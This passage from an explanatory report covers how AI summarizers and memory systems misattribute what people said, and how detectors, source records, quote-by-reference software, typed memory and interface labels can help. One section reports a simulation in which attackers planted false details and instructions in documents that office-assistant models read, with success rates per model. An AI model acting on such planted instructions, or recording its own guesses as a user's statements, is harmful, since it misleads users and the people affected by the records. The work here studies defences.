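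That model's errors on quoted sources consisted of 123 wrong sources, 53 misjudged commitments, and 150 missed or added events. A summary checker has an easier task because the summary already names the speaker and the event, so 25.3% probably understates how well the model could do at that task.

A newer judge did far better on speaker errors, but in an easier test. Khairy and colleagues had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each of 239 correct answers about meetings, and a judge built on the same model then scored the results:

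| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong order or time | 12 of 12 |
| Wrong speaker | 93 of 95 (98%) |
| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 (95%) |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 (79%) |

GPT-5.2 had to cite a transcript passage that contradicted each error it inserted, which excluded doubtful cases. The test also couldn't measure false alarms on sound answers, because it used only answers the judge had already approved. The 98% therefore isn't comparable with the 71–73% that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on naturally occurring speaker errors. A fair test of a current judge would use natural errors and count false alarms.

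Another approach checks only for statements attributed to the wrong speaker. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) uses prompts to have a model find phrases in a meeting summary that belong to a different speaker, preferably based on distinctive statements or self-references. This should help with "my team in Leeds can do it", but not with "okay with me", which anyone might have said.

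### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 attributions, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. These invented rates give a balanced accuracy of 85%, higher than any in the tables above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attributions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True attributions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
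| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct, because there are so many more true attributions to flag by mistake. In general, if *p* is the share of attributions that are false, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of true ones it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{Share of flags that are correct} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If a better summarizer got only 10 attributions wrong in 1,000, the same detector would raise 107 flags, of which 8 would be correct.

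Annotators in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) took about four minutes to check one statement against a document. At that speed, a reviewer would need nine hours to check the 135 flags and would spend more than six of them on accurate attributions. Checking all 1,000 attributions would take about 67 hours. The detector reduces the time needed to find each false attribution from 80 minutes to 13.5, but it misses 10 of them. If its weaknesses resemble those of the judges above, many of those 10 will be attributions that drop a user's hedge or replace a verb with a stronger one.

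Reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching every error. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 5% of true attributions instead of 10%, about 46% of its flags would be correct. If it caught all 50 false attributions but still wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones, 34% would be correct.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK* that tools for detecting invented references wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of valid ones. When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 96.7% of bad references, up from 83.7%, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of valid ones, up from 41.1%.

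In the legal test, the GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Liu and colleagues had put errors into half of the brief excerpts, so a larger share of both systems' flags would probably be wrong on documents with fewer errors.

The same caution applies to Khairy and colleagues' judge. On a separate set of 90 answers, 85% of its flags were correct and it caught 81% of the failures. But the researchers had deliberately made two-thirds of those answers weak or altered, and three judges built on another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the ratings treated as correct.

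### When annotators disagree

All these scores depend on someone deciding which attributions are false. The transcript is usually enough to check a quotation or a speaker's name, but often not enough to check a claim about what a speaker implied.

Some readers would accept "Dana suspects that her complaint about overtime was the reason" because people rarely ask such a question without suspecting something. Others would accept only that she asked whether it was. They agree on what she said but disagree about how much a question implies about what the person asking it believes. Havaldar and colleagues point out that personal and cultural background affects such readings.

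In their study, the annotators had written the definitions themselves and discussed practice examples. Their agreement was still only 0.711, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ferracane and colleagues' fact-checkers also often marked different wording as wrong.

Seo and colleagues examined how such disagreements affect benchmarks. They searched 1,749 examples from 14 datasets for doubtful labels, using four language models to choose which ones people should review. They judged 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.7% wrongly labeled. In two sets of dialogue summaries, 13% and 11% of the examples were ambiguous.

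Ambiguity most often came from missing or indirect context, followed by vague language and differences in background knowledge. In one case, the verdict depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

These problems limit the score that even a perfect detector could get. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong and the labels for the ambiguous 9.1% are no better than chance, it would score about 89%. A gap of two or three points between detectors may therefore be due more to errors in the labels than to a difference in the detectors' accuracy.

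Cleaning the data changed the rankings. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts, fell from second to fifth of the nine systems compared, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. But the cleaning may have favoured large language models, because annotators reviewed only cases where at least one such model disagreed with the original label. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to select these cases from the ranking, but other large models may tend to judge cases the same way.

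The definition of an error can matter as much as the labels. Kim and colleagues found that which citation checker ranked first depended on whether a real work with inaccurate details counted as a hallucination. Similarly, a detector that accepts "Dana suspects" would be correct on a benchmark that allows reasonable implications but wrong on one that requires explicit support.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that automatic metrics misestimate the accuracy of different systems inconsistently. A developer who uses a detector to rank summarizers therefore can't correct for its average error in the same way for all of them.

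Benchmark designers could reduce the problem by asking annotators separately who said something, whether the speaker stated or implied it, and how firmly. They could also publish each annotator's answers instead of only the majority's. A detector that rejected "Dana suspects" would then get partial credit if two of five annotators had rejected it too.

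## How to mark quotation, paraphrase and inference

An attribution is much easier to check if the system that wrote it also recorded its source. Otherwise, a reviewer has to search the whole conversation for a turn that might support a claim such as "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation". A system that links each attribution to a source as it writes can also block any attribution that has none.

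### A record for one attribution

An interface can show only the distinctions that the stored data contains. If a memory feature stores only "Dana believes her manager is retaliating", the interface can't show that the idea came from the assistant.

The table shows two sample records from Dana's chat, one for her question and one for the assistant's guess about it. Suppose that, as in an earlier example, she later added, "Sorry, it was only once. The other change was my idea."

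| Field | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Dana asked whether her manager had moved her deadline because she complained about overtime | Dana may suspect her manager of punishing her |
| Speaker or author | Dana | The assistant |
| Exact source passage | Turn 1: "My manager has moved my deadline twice. Could it be because I complained about overtime?" | The same passage, and turn 3: "I'm not sure." |
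| Kind | Paraphrase | Inference |
| Attitude | Asking | Guessing |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | 3 March, 10:16 |
| Later changes | 10:21, turn 5: Dana said her manager had moved the deadline only once | None; Dana has not confirmed the guess |

The inference is about Dana, but its author is the assistant. A record with a single field for "user" couldn't express that.

Corrections go in a separate field instead of replacing the original entry. Someone who acted on the record at 10:18 can then see what it contained at the time, and later readers can see that Dana corrected herself.

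The source field should list only passages that support the statement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that only influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The assistant's "It might be retaliation" probably influenced the summary of Dana's chat, but it isn't evidence of what Dana thinks. If the field listed everything the model had read, that sentence would appear beside "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation", and a hurried reviewer might take it as proof. The survey uses the term "candidate link" for a passage that may have contributed content but has not been shown to support it.

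### Copying quotations by reference

The safest way to produce a quotation is to have the model choose a passage and let ordinary software copy it. The software first numbers every sentence in the transcript, so Dana's question becomes 1.2, the second sentence of turn 1. The model then writes "Dana asked" followed by a reference to 1.2, and the software inserts the stored sentence between quotation marks.

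The model never types the quoted words, so it can't change them. If it refers to sentence 1.7 and there is no such sentence, the software returns an error. The software can also look up who wrote each turn, so it can block a summary that puts "Dana said" before sentence 2.1, "It might be retaliation", which the assistant wrote.

Quotations are harder to distort if the model must select whole sentences by number, though they take longer to read. If the system accepted character positions instead, quotations could be shorter, but the model could cut "I thought this was retaliation" out of "If I thought this was retaliation, I'd go to HR."

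This method protects only the text that the software inserts. If the model can type quotation marks elsewhere in the summary, it can still invent a quotation there, so the software has to remove those marks or check the quoted words against the transcript. The Ars Technica reporter asked a tool for verbatim material and received invented sentences, for which a tool that copied by reference would have had no passage to copy.

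An exact quotation can still be unfair. The model may quote a sarcastic remark, an option from an HR form that Dana pasted in, or a transcription error. In the meeting where the transcript dropped "Not" from Dana's "Not okay with me", the software would insert "Okay with me" and correctly report that the words appear under her name.

### Memory that requires a source

Paraphrases need a different safeguard, because there is no exact string to copy. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a memory system called MEMIR that makes a source compulsory. It stores exact passages from the conversation, cues such as names and dates that help a search, and claims, which are factual statements written by a model. Every claim and cue *x* must satisfy

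$$\emptyset \neq \text{sup}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$$

Here $\text{sup}(x)$ is the set of passages cited in support of *x*, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all stored passages. $\text{sup}(x)$ can't be empty and can't include other claims.

When a user asks a question, the search can match a passage, a cue or a claim, but only claims reach the answering model as facts. If the search finds a passage, the system looks up the claims based on it and discards the match if there are none. The answering model receives each claim with its passages and dates, along with an instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" when the claims don't answer the question.

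In one example, a search found both a plan for 3 pm and a later message moving it to 4 pm. MEMIR gave the answering model the later claim as direct evidence and kept the earlier one as history, much as the "later changes" field would.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and BEAM-100K. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1-mini, and another model graded the answers out of 100:

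| Test | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, one fact needed | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo, several facts needed | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| LoCoMo, dates and times | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo, open-domain questions | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM-100K, average of ten categories | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| BEAM-100K, contradictory statements | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| BEAM-100K, questions it should decline to answer | 37.5 | 25.0 |

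Requiring a source evidently doesn't have to make answers worse, and it may help most when a user has contradicted an earlier statement. BEAM-100K has only 400 questions divided among its categories, so each category's score is rough. MEMIR did worse than its best rival when an answer needed several facts, and it scored only 37.5 on questions it should have declined, despite the instruction. Writing these entries also takes extra computation.

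The scores measure answers, so they don't show how many claims MEMIR attributed to the wrong person. Its rule checks that a source exists, not that the source supports the claim. For example, "Dana believes her manager is retaliating" could satisfy the rule by citing the assistant's "It might be retaliation". If an assistant repeated a false memory in a reply, a later claim could cite that reply as its source. A stricter rule would require each claim to cite at least one passage from the person it names, unless the system labels the claim as an inference.

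### Showing a label or enforcing it

A source label is useful only if the model or the software around it acts on it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels that a model can see with rules that software enforces. Six models each played an office assistant that handled payment details and contacts for 20 invented companies over 60 simulated sessions. The user supplied some details, and others arrived in documents such as a supplier's email. Some documents contained false details or instructions planted by an attacker.

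Motwani tested three arrangements:

- **No source information.** The notes didn't show where a detail came from.
- **Labels.** The software marked notes as trusted if the user had supplied the detail, and as untrusted if the model had written them after reading an outside document. The model could see the labels but could ignore them.
- **Enforced rules.** The software also kept trusted and untrusted notes apart, gave priority to the user's statements, and asked the user before acting on an untrusted detail.

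The table shows how often planted items later caused a wrong action. It also shows how often, in separate runs without an attacker, the assistant completed a request correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no source / labels / enforced | Correct without asking: no source / labels / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
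| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but clearly not for Llama and GPT-6.1 Terra. When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted notes were available, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini acted on them in none of 566 cases, whereas Llama did so in 347 of 349. A developer who relies on labels alone therefore depends on how one model treats them, and the next version may treat them differently.

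The enforced rules required every model in this test to involve the user equally often. Each run without an attacker had 105 requests and 15 legitimate details from outside documents. The assistant had to involve the user the first time it acted on each detail, which is 15 times in 105 requests, or 14%. This rate depended on how many outside details the assistant needed, not on how often it used them. Claude Sonnet and Gemini asked the user themselves, but Llama never did, so the software sent about 10 confirmation requests per 100 tasks.

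Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, which removed some legitimate information along with the planted items. When the rules were enforced, the needed detail was missing for 1–7% of requests, partly because some models had never saved it.

Labels without enforced rules were more annoying for users of the cautious models. The user would answer a question, and the system would later merge that answer with an untrusted note on the same subject. The merged note became untrusted, so the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. The system was making the opposite misattribution, treating the user's statement as an outsider's.

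Source labels also made it possible to undo mistakes. When Motwani withdrew the documents that contained planted items, all the labeled notes derived from them disappeared. Without labels, 67–93% of the saved items remained. The test didn't measure how many correct notes also disappeared.

The planted texts were simple and the simulated user always knew the right answer, so in practice the design could protect less well and have greater drawbacks. It also needs one change to keep an accurate record of what people said, because the software stores an outside detail as the user's own statement once the user approves it. That may be harmless for a supplier's bank account, but for an accusation, the record should show that Dana confirmed it when asked and include the wording of the question.

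### Links from notes to the transcript

Meeting tools already let readers trace some statements to their source. Google (2025) added timestamps to the notes that its Gemini assistant takes in Google Meet, as in "Sophie discussed the updated marketing plan (00:08:32)". Clicking the timestamp opens the transcript at that point. Granola, a note-taking app, puts a magnifying glass beside each note to show its source in the transcript or the user's own notes, according to Granola's *AI-enhanced notes*.

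A timestamp takes the reader to a moment in the discussion, but the reader still has to decide whether the words there support the note. If it links to a transcript, the reader sees only what the software transcribed. If Dana said "Not okay with me" and the software missed the "Not", a link from the note "Dana agreed to drop the second review" would lead to "Okay with me". A link to the audio would let the reader hear the full sentence.

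Google Meet has also begun to mark attitudes. *New ways to customize AI-generated meeting notes* (Google, 2026) describes a decisions section that sorts items into Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed and Shelved. This lets the model record a tentative discussion without presenting it as a decision. But the label applies to the group, so "Aligned" could still hide one person's objection. The model could also choose the wrong label, since summarizing models are known to mistake discussion for agreement.

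Google warns that a meeting summary can be incomplete or inaccurate, and lists breaches of its usage policy, connection problems and unsuitable meeting length as the causes. A user who reads that list might not realize that a summary can misreport someone even when none of these problems occurs.

### Styling for generated text

Granola shows the user's own notes in black and the text the software added in grey, according to its *Editing your enhanced notes*. The colours help the person who took the notes, but they don't separate paraphrase from inference. Grey text might be almost exactly what Dana said or a guess at her motives. Black text can also be wrong about what she said, if a colleague misheard her and typed the mistake.

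Apple italicizes notification summaries on the iPhone. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* explains that the feature shortens both direct messages and groups of notifications, and that tapping a summary reveals the full text. If Dana texts her question to her sister, the sister's phone might show *Thinks manager is retaliating*. Her sister could correct that impression with one tap, so being able to open the full text from the summary is a better safeguard than a warning in a settings menu.

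MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia 15.3 Launching Soon* (2025) reproduces Apple's release notes for the change, which added the italics alongside a small symbol. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) liked the idea because italics sound "like a different voice". Readers who know the convention may agree, but italics can also mean emphasis, a title or a foreign word, so italics alone don't show a new user that a model wrote the sentence.

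Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in the same update, after the BBC and others complained that they misrepresented headlines. According to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*, Apple brought them back in iOS 26 with a different style from other summaries, the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and a warning in red that users see when they first turn them on. The explicit label is clearer than italics. There is a good case for using it on summaries of personal messages too, since a misquoted friend is less able than a news organization to get Apple to respond to a complaint.

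A page would be tiring to read if it had separate colours for quotations, paraphrases and inferences, a link after every sentence and a confidence label on each verb. Readers would probably stop noticing the marks.

A model can also choose the wrong label. If it wrongly marks "Dana suspects her manager" as a paraphrase, the label makes the error look checked. Software can confirm that a quotation matches a turn and that the turn has Dana's name on it, but telling paraphrase from inference takes judgement. Model judges performed close to chance when deciding whether a summary had changed a speaker's meaning. A sensible compromise is to show readers two styles, one for exact words copied by software and one for everything worded by a model. The stored record can still distinguish paraphrase from inference, and the interface can show the distinction when someone opens the source.

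### What ChatGPT's Sources show

In May 2026, OpenAI added a control that shows some of the context behind a personalized answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI now calls it Sources. It can appear below a reply and list a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email. Depending on the source, the user can open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

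This would help Dana find a false entry that had affected an answer. But Sources shows what contributed to a reply, not whether a statement about her is supported. If the false memory about retaliation made an email colder, Sources might correctly list that memory, but Dana would still need to know which of her messages it came from and whether she had said it there.

To fix a false entry, Dana should correct or delete the memory itself and check the other places where it may appear, including the memory summary and the chat it came from. The "Not relevant" option misdescribes a false statement, and "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT refers to something but leaves the original source in place. Some versions of saved memory include a version history, which could show her when an entry changed.

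If Dana sends someone a link to the chat, that person sees the personalized reply but not the memories listed as its sources. Leaving them out protects Dana's privacy but gives the recipient less to check the reply against.

### Wording and confirmation

Words alone can mark an inference if they identify who is making it. "I infer that Dana suspects her manager" is clear in a chat with an assistant, but if an employee forwards it to HR in a document, "I" could refer to the employee. "The AI summary infers" remains clear when the text is copied elsewhere.

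For an accusation or a consent, labelling the inference may not be enough, because someone may act on it anyway. The system should ask the person before recording it. A simple "Are you accusing your manager of retaliation?" invites a yes or a no, and people tend to go along with restatements of their views. It is better to show Dana her words and offer alternatives:

> You asked whether your overtime complaint was the reason for the deadline changes. What should the record say?
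>
> - Only that I asked this
> - That I suspect retaliation
> - That I am accusing my manager of retaliation
> - Something else

If the system asks a user to confirm an inference and she doesn't answer, it should keep only the question she originally asked. In a meeting, the system should check with the person it is about to quote, because an organizer who approves the minutes can't confirm that another participant consented to something.

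Frequent requests for confirmation would soon defeat their purpose. Motwani cites field studies of browser security warnings, in which the share of people who clicked through varied widely and could be high, and a 2026 paper arguing that repeated approval requests wear down the attention they depend on. In Motwani's simulation with Llama, planted items succeeded 5% of the time when the user approved one bad request in ten, and 15% when the user approved half of them. Systems should therefore ask rarely enough that each request seems important. Dana will answer more carefully if a system asks her to confirm only accusations, consents and promises than if it also asks whether she likes Nirvana.

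### Whether readers notice

Links and labels could improve a record without helping readers understand it better. A link helps only if someone opens it, and a row of timestamps may make notes look verified even if nobody has checked them. Google, Granola and Apple explain how their features work but don't report whether the features help readers catch more errors.

The experiments on human review give some indirect evidence. Knowing that an AI had written a summary didn't noticeably protect its readers, so the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" may not help much by itself. Looking for errors in a police report or watching the footage gave some protection. Both require the reader to do something, so a link to the right sentence seems more promising than a general warning.

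To test whether links and labels help readers catch misattributions, researchers could give people summaries with a few planted misattributions, vary the links and labels, and count the errors found, the accurate statements wrongly rejected and the links opened. Some links should lead to passages that don't support the statement. If readers accept those statements more readily than statements with no link, the links are raising trust without improving detection. Asking readers whether they trust a summary wouldn't be enough, because people can misjudge how much it influences them.

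### Keeping the transcript

All of these designs require keeping the original words, and people have good reasons to object to that. A transcript of a meeting may contain a remark about someone's health, a joke at a client's expense or criticism of a manager. It also records people who had no part in the decision being documented.

The usual AI recap in Microsoft Teams required transcription to be on. According to Microsoft (2026), a newer option launched in November summarizes the live meeting without saving a transcript or recording. The summary stays in the organizer's storage for 120 days by default.

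Storing claims about what users said without storing their actual words suits organizations that prohibit transcripts, but if a claim is wrong, the best evidence against it is gone. Users' words are more private, but claims about what they said can still circulate.

A compromise is to keep the full transcript for a short period, send each person the statements attributed to them, and give them time to object. The system could then delete everything except the passages behind decisions, promises and objections, with a few turns on either side. This would reveal much less than a full transcript, but it would also limit what anyone could prove later. The saved passages can support the claim that Dana said something, but they can't establish that she never said something else.

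If nobody is allowed to keep a transcript, the recap should contain less. It could list the subjects discussed and the tasks people confirmed before the call ended, and leave out individual opinions. A summary without names can still be wrong, but it is less likely to attribute to a particular person an opinion they didn't express.

### Which design suits which record

The right amount of marking depends on who will read the record and what they might do with it:

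| | Casual chat | Meeting minutes | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | A source for every memory entry | Sources for decisions, tasks and objections; the transcript until people have had time to correct the minutes | Sources for every attribution, the original and a history of edits |
| Shown | Ordinary text, with sources on request | Links beside decisions and named positions | Exact words for important statements; inferences in a separate part with their author |
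| Confirmed | Accusations and consents before the system stores or sends them | Promises and consents, by the person named | Important statements, by the person quoted where possible; everything else by a reviewer using the original |

In casual chat, most restatements disappear from view within minutes, and the user is there to object. Marking every sentence would make the assistant tedious. Misattribution becomes dangerous when the system writes a memory entry or sends something to another person, so it should require a source then. Enforced rules are worth the extra work here, because the model that later reads the entry may ignore a label.

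**Meeting minutes** have readers who weren't present. Google Meet can send notes to everyone invited, including people outside the organization and people who didn't attend. Those readers need to know who took which position, but they don't need a source for small talk. The minutes should quote objections in the objector's own words, since dissent is easily lost in a group summary. The minutes should go first to the people they name. A message listing the two things Dana apparently promised is easier for her to check than four pages of notes.

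An **official record**, such as a social worker's case note or a police report, can affect someone for years, so careful marking is worth the extra reading time and some clutter. The client's words and the professional's conclusions should never appear in the same sentence. "Client said, 'I can't go on like this'" belongs in one part of the note, and "Social worker's assessment: possible suicidal thoughts" in another, under the social worker's name. A model's inference should stay out of the note unless the social worker adopts it as their own.

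The edit history also needs protection from the organization that keeps it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found few systems that reported making their logs tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected. If a council can quietly replace the source passage after a client complains, a link to that passage proves very little. The client should receive a copy of the note and the passages it cites while the original recording still exists.
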